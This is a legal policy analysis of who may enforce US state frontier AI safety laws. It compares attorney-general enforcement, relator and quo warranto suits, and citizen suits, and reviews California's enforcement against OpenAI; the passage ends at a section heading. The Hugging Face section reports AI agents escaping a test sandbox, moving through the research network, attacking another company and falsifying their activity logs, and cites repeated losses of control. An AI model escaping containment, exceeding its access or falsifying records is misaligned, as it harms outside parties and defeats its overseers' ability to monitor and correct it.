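# Enforcing Frontier AI Laws: Options Between Attorney-General Monopoly and Open Citizen Suits

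## Who may enforce frontier AI laws today, and what could be varied

Frontier AI laws are statutes aimed at the few companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. Three American states have passed one: California with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025; New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025; and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. All three require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, follow what they have published, and report serious incidents to the state. If a large developer fails to do so, only the attorney general, the state's elected chief lawyer, may sue it for a penalty.

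Under an attorney-general monopoly, only the attorney general may go to court to enforce a statute. At the other extreme, citizen suits let people sue to enforce a public law even if they have suffered no special harm, as far as the constitution allows. Other fields of law have long used arrangements in between, where a private person supplies information or effort and a public official keeps some control over the case.

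### What the three acts require

The acts share most of their wording. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's legislators first used a test based on computing power, then switched to California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

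"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

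A large developer's central duty is to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document stating how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that trigger concern, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the risks of using a model inside the company before anyone outside has access. The three legislatures left the content to the developers, and none set a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. A lawyer alleging a breach of the framework must therefore prove that the company departed from its own document. The company may rewrite that document if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York's legislature, unlike California's and Illinois's, asked for a description "in detail", and detailed commitments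 are easier to enforce.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report with each new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Large developers must also send a state agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

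From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the act's main step beyond the other two states. An earlier version of California's bill included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators struck them out, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The audit may be the most useful duty for enforcement, because nothing else in the three acts gives the public an outsider's view of a developer's compliance.

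Only California's act is in force so far. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's act takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later.

### Who may sue, and for how much

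The remedy in all of the enforcement clauses is a civil penalty, a sum that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay as punishment. It does not require a criminal conviction.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general exclusively |
| Cap, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
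| Express denial of a private right of action | None | Yes | Yes |
| Fines an agency may impose | None | $1,000 a day over disclosure filings | $1,000 a day over disclosure filings |
| Where penalties go | No clause | No clause | A fund of the attorney general |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

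A private right of action lets a private person sue over a breach of a statute. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both expressly rule out reading one into their text. California's statute has no such clause. Its text, reproduced in the online archive of AI laws AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the word "only" to restrict who may recover the civil penalty, but does not restrict who may bring other kinds of suit.

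The New York and Illinois clauses stop a court from finding a private right of action in the act, but their practical effect is unclear. They don't affect other law, and both legislatures added a separate section preserving all existing rights and remedies. Someone injured by a model in Chicago can therefore still sue for negligence. Defendants will surely contest whether such a plaintiff may use a breach of the framework to prove negligence.

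California's legislators also preserved existing remedies, but they did not pair that clause with a bar on private suits. This leaves more room to argue that private parties can sue, for instance under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general statute against unlawful business practices. Still, the only people to whom the act gives an express right to sue are employees who work on safety risks, and only over retaliation. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes this as a private right of action with fee-shifting. The court may award legal fees to an employee who wins, but the clause provides none for an employer who wins. The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge could reasonably conclude that the legislators deliberately left everyone else without a right to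 sue.

California and New York both cut their maximum penalties before enactment. Amendments to SB 53 lowered the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's amendment lowered the caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. But none of the acts contains a rule for counting violations. If a company skips a promised safeguard for a month, a court might find one violation or thirty, so the maximum total penalty will be unclear until a court decides.

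Two gaps in the clauses affect every design that follows. First, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also provide transparency and incident reports and make honest statements. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, faces no penalty under these clauses for neglecting those duties. Second, the clauses provide only for monetary penalties, so an attorney general who wants a court to order a developer to run the tests it promised must rely on another law.

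### The open end: damages for the injured

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Targeted News Service, which carries her announcement, describes the draft as addressing harms caused by developers' AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* specifies that they would sue for damages, meaning money to compensate for a loss.

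Two proposals similar to the CLAIM draft would allow both public enforcement and private lawsuits. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to treat AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals among those who could sue. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has circulated a model bill that goes further by allowing class actions, banning forced arbitration and giving plaintiffs six years to sue after discovering an injury.

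A right to damages, however, would not cover most of what the three state acts forbid, because their duties exist to prevent a catastrophe and apply long before one. Suppose a developer's framework promises a test for bioweapons knowledge before each release, the developer skips the test, and nothing bad happens. The developer has broken the law in all three states (in Illinois, from 2028), but nobody has a loss to recover, so a damages statute gives nobody a claim. Courts also require plaintiffs to have standing, a stake in the dispute, and a member of the public who is merely worried about the skipped test may not have it. The CLAIM draft is therefore "open" in that it would help a large class of people sue, but it would still leave a harmless breach of a framework to the attorney general. Only a citizen suit, or a design between that and an attorney-general monopoly, would let anyone else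 enforce the law against such a breach.

### The argument for each end

The acts are full of terms that need interpretation, such as "material" and "severity", and defenders of public enforcement argue that one office will tend to read them more consistently than many plaintiffs in many courts would. The attorney general can also call on the state agencies that receive developers' confidential reports. Another argument is that public enforcement better protects confidential information. The three legislatures exempted incident reports and internal risk assessments from public-records laws, and they let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. A private suit could undo some of this protection, because each side in American litigation can demand the other's documents. Judges can restrict who sees them, but the lawyers for a competitor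 with a plausible complaint would still have access.

Public officials can also show restraint, for example by letting a late filing go. A lawyer whose income depends on settlements has less reason to do so, and the result may be litigation abuse, which means suing for a settlement, a competitive advantage or delay when the claim has little merit or public value. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, calls private AI suits by for-profit lawyers "vigilante actions" and argues that state enforcers already have the tools they need because fraud and deception are unlawful whatever software a company uses. That argument is fair for an AI product that cheats its customers but weaker for the skipped bioweapons test, where there may be no customer and no deception.

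On the other side, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks and fix them before release. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley says parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently.

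Critics of a monopoly also worry about the attorney general's capacity and incentives to enforce the law. An attorney general enforces many other statutes with a limited staff, and a case against a frontier developer would be long and technical, for a penalty that may not exceed $1 million. An attorney general may also have political reasons not to sue, such as wanting the industry's goodwill or wanting to avoid a conflict with the federal government. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

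Violations may also escape notice because some of the statutes don't send incident reports directly to the attorney general. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, but incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may forward them but doesn't have to. An earlier version of SB 53 sent them to the attorney general. The New York office that receives reports must "consider" forwarding them. The attorney general receives reports directly only in Illinois.

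These arguments are structural, and apart from California's suit against OpenAI, there has been little enforcement of AI safety rules to test them against. How much private plaintiffs would help depends mainly on which violations they can see. Anyone can check online whether a framework is missing or a new model came out without a transparency report, but so can the attorney general's office. Only the company's employees, its auditors and whoever gets its documents in a lawsuit can see whether it ran the tests it promised. Opening the courts to everyone would therefore help least where violations are hardest to find, unless insiders also have a reason to talk, such as a reward.

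### Five choices behind every design

An enforcement clause involves at least five choices, and a legislature can make each one separately, so "public or private" is too coarse a question for choosing among the designs.

Some designs allow enforcement by a relator, a private person who starts or conducts a case in the name of the state. Where the relator needs leave to sue, the case cannot begin without the attorney general's permission. A qui tam suit can begin without that permission, but the government may take the case over or stop it.

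The power to start a case is separate from the power to control it, which includes deciding whether to settle, on what terms, and whether to appeal. A private person may start a case and soon lose control of it. This protects the state against a bad settlement but may also discourage people from starting cases.

The remedy can be a penalty, damages or an injunction. An injunction brings the plaintiff no money, so it attracts people who want the conduct to change, though a rival or an opponent of the technology might also seek one to cause delay.

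Penalties usually go to the public treasury, but a statute can set aside a share for the person who brought the case or provided the tip. Public enforcers can also have a financial interest in penalties, as in Illinois, where the money goes into a fund that belongs to the office that sues for it.

Finally, a law can vary who pays the lawyers. In American courts each side normally pays its own. Under one-way fee-shifting, a developer that loses pays the plaintiff's legal fees, but a plaintiff who loses doesn't pay the developer's. This can increase the incentive to sue so much that it undoes the other choices. A plaintiff's lawyer may find a case worth bringing for the fees alone, even if the whole penalty goes to the state.

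The table shows the usual form of each design. An enforcement petition is a formal request for a public enforcer to act, and the law requires the enforcer to respond in a set way, such as by a deadline or with written reasons. A whistleblower bounty is paid to an informant as a share of a penalty that their tip led the enforcer to collect.

| Design | Who starts | Who controls | Remedy | Who gets the money | Who pays the lawyers |
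|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-general monopoly | Attorney general | Attorney general | Penalty | State | State |
| Leave to sue | Relator, with permission | Relator, under supervision | What the state could seek | State | Relator |
| Qui tam suit | Relator | State if it steps in, otherwise relator | Penalty, damages to the state | State, less relator's share | Developer, if relator wins |
| Enforcement petition | Attorney general, after a request | Attorney general | Penalty | State | State |
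| Complaint, then private suit | Complainant, if the enforcer fails to act | Complainant | Set by statute | State or shared | Often developer, if complainant wins |
| Whistleblower bounty | Attorney general, after a tip | Attorney general | Penalty | State, less informant's share | State |
| Injunction-only suit | Private plaintiff | Plaintiff | Injunction | Nobody | Each side, unless fees shift |
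| Approved bodies or local prosecutors | Listed body or prosecutor | The same | Set by statute | Set by statute | The body or a public budget |
| Citizen suit | Anyone with standing | Plaintiff | Injunction, sometimes penalty | State | Often developer, if plaintiff wins |
| Private right to damages | Injured person | Plaintiff | Damages | Plaintiff | Plaintiff, often out of the award |

Litigation abuse is most likely when one private person starts the case, controls it, profits from it and risks nothing by losing. Each intermediate design removes at least one of those conditions, but usually also weakens the motive to sue.

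### Whether Congress will leave states the choice

States can use these designs only if federal law lets them regulate frontier AI. Congress can preempt, or override, state law, and several draft bills would do so. In June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft with a three-year preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During those three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), while large developers would have federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft from September 2026 would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care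 on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Neither draft looked close to passing that autumn. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress seemed unlikely to act on AI's larger risks before the November elections, and that the only measure that might plausibly pass concerned electricity costs.

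The effect of any override would depend on its wording. A ban on enforcing laws that target model development would suspend SB 53 whoever the plaintiff was, so a state could not avoid it by having a relator or an approved body sue. The Fulcrum summarises one federal policy framework that calls for a single national AI standard and warns against open-ended liability, but would still let states enforce their own laws protecting children, consumers and public safety. Under such an override, an enforcement design based on a general consumer statute would be more likely to survive than one written into a frontier AI act.

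## How attorneys general have enforced AI safety rules so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had sole power to enforce it for less than a year. He appears not to have asked a court to impose the act's penalty. Most of the record is two episodes involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In February a watchdog group publicly accused the company of breaching SB 53, and there was no visible response. In July the company's AI agents attacked another business, and Bonta sued four months later under older, more general laws.

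### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which classifies models by risk and commits OpenAI to safeguards. SB 53 now makes those commitments binding.

Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI released the model without them.

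OpenAI denied any breach and said the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report it had published with the model, where it explained that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

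The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not rule out such autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. It added that a company should clarify an unclear rule before a release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and thought the rule was clear enough.

A judge could plausibly side with either party. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework, but it's unclear whether a clarification in a separate safety report is a revision, an interpretation or an excuse. The initial investigation would also have been fairly easy, because the watchdog built its allegation from documents OpenAI had published, which set out both the rule and the company's reason for not applying it.

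Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It appears to have announced nothing about the release since then. Outsiders can't tell whether the office never looked into the release, accepted OpenAI's reading, or is still investigating. Such secrecy is reasonable, since news of an investigation can hurt an innocent company and warn a guilty one. But when only one office can sue and it says nothing, OpenAI's reading stands by default, and other developers with loosely worded frameworks get no ruling to guide them.

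### The Hugging Face attack

The second episode began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the company's account. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox's only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

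About 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

SB 53's reporting duty did not bring the attack to the state's attention. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for one. Nobody had died or been hurt, and the act excludes deception by a model during a test designed to provoke it. That result is debatable, because a test of hacking skill may not count as a test designed to provoke falsified logs. But a prosecutor would struggle to penalise OpenAI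 for not filing a report that the responsible agency considered unnecessary. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI then asked California for more regulation, as Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported. It also let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the attack. Their access covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Those facts would matter most in a lawsuit, and getting them would require the power to demand documents.

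### The investigation and the lawsuit

Attorneys general can use that power before they sue. In August, fifteen of them wrote to Altman to demand that OpenAI preserve every record of the breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. A year earlier, he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

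On 30 September, Attorney General Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, while assuring customers and the public that it strictly controlled such tests. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He describes further attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information and one in which agents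 gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The admission does not establish how serious each event was. Bonta said at his press conference that the events involved both loss of control and access to other parties' networks and websites, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

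He says he can't be more specific because OpenAI has withheld the details. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his allegation that the company refused to describe "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit may be partly a way to get information, because once a case is under way, a judge can order a reluctant defendant to produce documents and answer questions under oath.

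OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that Bonta seemed to be singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment, its term for these incidents, seriously and would keep working with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His objection has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it is a weak defence, because other companies' failures don't excuse OpenAI's, and none of the others has disclosed an attack quite like this one. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits took a broader approach, naming five AI developers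 as defendants and asking only for an injunction.

### Why Bonta relied on older law

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the part of California's civil code that deals with public nuisances, which are conditions that harm or endanger the community at large. The caption and the opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53, and press reports of the suit list no other claims.

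SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the UCL prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, which lets a plaintiff rely on the breach of another statute. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, an allegation that would fit such a claim. But the only civil penalties in that summary are the UCL's, at $2,500 per violation, so the case does not look like a first test of SB 53's penalty clause.

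Bonta's choice makes sense because SB 53's enforcement clause lets him seek only money, whereas under the UCL and nuisance law he can also seek an injunction, disgorgement (the surrender of profits from the wrongdoing) and abatement (an order to end the nuisance). SB 53 is also about catastrophic risk, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far below the act's thresholds for that. OpenAI could have spent years arguing that the monitoring it neglected was not about catastrophic risk. Under the UCL, the state can win by showing that OpenAI misled its customers about its safeguards.

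His office had also signalled its preference in January 2025, before SB 53 existed, when it issued advisories asserting that existing law already covered misuse of AI and pointing to the UCL's "broad, sweeping language" (summarised in WilmerHale's *California AG Issues AI Advisories*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI expects that the UCL will probably be used to enforce another California statute too, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data but has no enforcement clause.

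The suit is weaker evidence for an attorney-general monopoly because the attorney general has no monopoly over the UCL. Local prosecutors can also sue under it, as can private plaintiffs who have lost money or property. The suit therefore shows how an attorney general behaves when others can also sue, as the four nonprofits already had, but not how well he would enforce a duty that only he can enforce.

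### What the penalties could come to

The UCL sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as one violation. The numbers below come from the complaint, as Headwaters Wire reports them.

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $2,500 |
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
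| An agent that joined the attack | about 700 | about $1.75 million |
| A single hostile action by an agent | about 17,600 | about $44 million |

Perhaps the most natural reading of the complaint counts each loss of control as a violation, which would produce at most $400,000 in penalties across the two defendants. That sum would be negligible to a company that trains frontier models. Under SB 53, a single violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, as much as 400 violations of the UCL.

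The claim that OpenAI misled people gives Bonta a better chance of a large penalty. California courts have no fixed unit for counting UCL violations, and in consumer cases they have sometimes counted each person deceived. By that count, if OpenAI's assurances about testing misled 100,000 customers, the maximum would be $250 million per defendant. OpenAI would surely respond that few customers read those assurances, let alone relied on them. Until a judge decides how to count violations, the injunction is the more predictable threat, since it could change how the company runs its tests regardless of the penalty.

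### What other states have done

New York's and Illinois's acts are not yet in force, so attorneys general outside California have also had to use general law. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, claiming that the company had knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively while concealing serious risks (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida's consumer-protection statute allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

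Kentucky has sued Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, alleging that it misled parents and children about the service's safety. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* lists a permanent injunction, civil penalties and disgorgement of profits among the state's demands.

The Florida and Kentucky suits are evidence against the worry that attorneys general will avoid conflict with AI companies. Florida's attorney general named one of the industry's best-known executives as a defendant. But both suits concern products the public uses and harms people say they have suffered. They are much closer to ordinary consumer protection than to enforcement of the frontier acts, where the typical violation is a company breaking a promise about an internal test.

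### Staff, and the cases that get attention

After SB 53 passed, the law firm Jenner & Block anticipated enforcement efforts from Bonta's office in its briefing *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Bonta's complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides himself: a senior assistant attorney general, two supervising deputies and five deputies. That is a serious commitment of staff for one case, and a well-funded defendant can keep such a team busy for years. The same specialists would probably examine a disputed framework or a missing safeguard at another developer.

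An attorney general's office with few specialists has to choose which cases to pursue, and it could reasonably put the Hugging Face attack ahead of the alleged breach in February. The attack was an easy choice because it had an identifiable victim that went public, worldwide press coverage and a defendant that admitted its agents were responsible. The alleged breach had none of these. It rested on a disagreement about the wording of a technical document, and losing in court would have embarrassed the state in the first case under its new law.

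The frontier acts are supposed to work before anyone is harmed, but a violation that harms no one can be hard to detect. If OpenAI had neglected the same monitoring in July but no agent had found the flaw in the package service, Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect and OpenAI would have had no incident to disclose. If Bonta's allegation is right, OpenAI would still have been breaking its own framework, but only its staff could have known.

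## Suits that need the attorney general's leave

An attorney general who lacks the lawyers for a case can give a private party, called a relator, leave to bring it in the state's name. English law has allowed such cases for centuries. Because the state is formally the plaintiff, the relator doesn't have to show a loss of their own. This avoids the standing problem that would defeat most private suits over a skipped safety test.

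California's best documented suit requiring the attorney general's leave is quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority". Californians use it mostly to remove people from public offices they may not lawfully hold. Under the state's *Code of Civil Procedure section 803*, the attorney general may sue, on a private party's complaint, any person or company that unlawfully holds a public office or exercises a franchise, a privilege granted by a government. But nobody needs a franchise to train an AI model, so section 803 would not reach a developer that ignored its framework. A legislature would have to write a leave clause into the frontier act itself, and quo warranto is the obvious model.

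### From application to court

According to *Quo Warranto* (1990), a guide by the California Attorney General's Office, the applicant first serves papers on the proposed defendant and then on the attorney general. The papers include a complaint ready for filing, a sworn statement of facts and a legal argument. The proposed defendant has 15 days to object, or 20 if served outside the county where the case would be heard, and the applicant then has 10 days to reply. The deputy attorney general handling the application can ask either side for more.

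The attorney general's office wants detailed facts that rest on direct evidence. It does not accept allegations "on information and belief", the phrase American plaintiffs use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove. In *Lamb v. Webb* (1907), the California Supreme Court let the attorney general insist on sworn statements so specific that a false one could lead to a perjury charge. That requirement stops speculative suits, but it would also stop most outsiders with a well-founded suspicion about an AI company's internal tests, because they have to apply before any court gives them the power to demand documents.

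The attorney general then grants leave only if quo warranto is the right procedure, the application raises a substantial question of law or fact, and a court's answer would serve the public interest. Under a leave clause written for frontier AI, the procedure would rarely be in dispute, so the decision would usually depend on the other two tests.

It's not clear how strong a case the "substantial question" test requires. The guide says the office does not predict who will win, but a few lines later it asks for "a substantial likelihood of success". In a more recent opinion, the California Attorney General's Office again said it was not trying to resolve the merits. The looser reading would suit frontier AI better, since the first cases will depend on wording that no court has interpreted.

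Under the public-interest test, the office can refuse leave to sue over a private dispute even when the law is unclear. In a 1997 opinion, the California Attorney General's Office refused leave in a case between two factions of a private corporation because the public had no interest in which of them won. Bonta and Lee (2024) refused the nonprofit Government Watchdogs leave to sue for the removal of a local conservation district director, finding neither a substantial issue nor a public benefit.

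An applicant who is about to run out of time on a related claim can ask for provisional leave, which allows the complaint to be filed immediately. The applicant can then do nothing more than have the summons issued until the attorney general's office decides.

### Who runs the case and who pays

If the attorney general grants leave, the relator files in the name of the People of the State of California "on the relation of" themselves. The court has no power to hear a case filed without leave. The relator's own lawyers litigate the case, but the attorney general can require advance approval of every filing, order changes to the complaint, dismiss the case over the relator's objection and forbid an appeal.

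The relator normally has to post a $500 bond, which protects the state if the court orders the plaintiff to pay costs. A legislature would have to raise that figure for a case against a frontier developer. The relator also pays their own lawyers and gets no share of the fine, which is at most $5,000 and goes to the State Treasury. Only a relator who is personally entitled to the disputed office can collect damages. People therefore apply because they care about the result and can afford to.

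Quo warranto traditionally puts the burden of proof on the defendant, who must show a right to the office. A legislature could copy this and make a developer prove that it ran the tests it promised, which seems fair because the developer has the records. Quo warranto is also available only while the wrong continues, so an office-holder who steps down escapes it. Legislators should not copy that rule, because a company could then skip a test before a release, run it once someone applied for leave, and face no case.

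### How often California says yes

The California Attorney General's Office published seven decisions on applications for leave in 2026, up to mid-November. It granted six and refused one, and none of the proposed defendants was a company. Six of the seven applications concerned someone's right to a local post, such as a seat on a school or water board. The other came from San Diego's police union, which wants the city to restore benefits after an earlier quo warranto suit overturned a 2012 ballot measure.

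The six-in-seven success rate overstates an applicant's chances, because since 1963 the attorney general's office has published only the decisions it considers useful as precedents and has sent the rest as letters. People outside the office cannot easily count those letters, which include the only known refusal in an AI case.

The list also gives a rough idea of how long decisions take, because the opinion numbers appear to begin with the year and month of the request. If they do, the office decided one water-board application in about a month, but took about 16 months to refuse an application against a school superintendent and about 20 to grant the police union's. A frontier developer might release several new models in 20 months.

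An applicant who is refused leave can go to court but is very unlikely to succeed. Judges will overturn a refusal only if it was "extreme and clearly indefensible", and as of 1990 no California court had ever ordered an attorney general to grant leave. In *City of Campbell v. Mosk* (1961), the court said that a substantial legal issue gives the attorney general discretion over whether to consent, rejecting the applicant's argument that it required consent.

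### The English rule

English judges went further and held that courts cannot review the attorney general's refusal to give leave. The leading case is *Gouriet v Union of Post Office Workers*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1977 (officially reported in 1978).

In January 1977 the postal workers' union told its members to stop handling mail to and from South Africa for a week, in protest at the treatment of black trade unionists there. Interfering with the mail was a crime. John Gouriet, secretary of the National Association for Freedom, asked the attorney general, Sam Silkin, for leave to seek an injunction. Silkin refused the same day and gave no reasons. According to *The Relator Injunction*, a case note in the Sydney Law Review, a High Court judge then held that he could not act without Silkin's consent, but the Court of Appeal gave Gouriet a temporary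 injunction on the Saturday, a day before the boycott was due to start.

In the Court of Appeal, Lord Denning thought that judges should be able to review a refusal of consent, though not a grant. If one attorney general after another declined to act, he warned, "the law becomes a dead letter". The Lords rejected this view, and Gouriet had by then conceded that no court could review Silkin's decision. The Lords held that a member of the public with no special interest could not get an injunction or a declaration without the attorney general's consent. Gouriet's lawyers had argued that leave exists only to weed out frivolous claims, which judges can do themselves. Lord Wilberforce replied that weighing the public interest in such a dispute was a political judgment, which the attorney general was better placed to make.

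Silkin did explain himself, but to Parliament, in a statement on 27 January (Hansard, 1977). He had feared that an injunction would inflame the dispute and spread it well beyond the two groups of workers involved, when nobody yet knew whether those workers would follow the union's instruction. He also pointed out that anyone could start a criminal prosecution once an offence had been committed. Sir Michael Havers, for the opposition, replied that nothing in the statement would allay suspicions about the political use of Silkin's discretion.

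Two safeguards made the English rule easier to defend. Members of Parliament could question Silkin in person within two weeks of his decision. And if he blocked an injunction, private citizens could still prosecute, a right that Lord Diplock valued as protection against a "capricious, corrupt or biased" failure by the authorities. The frontier acts give private citizens no similar way to seek penalties themselves. If legislators added the English rule to these acts, an attorney general's refusal would be final in practice, with only the next election as a check.

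### Musk's application against OpenAI

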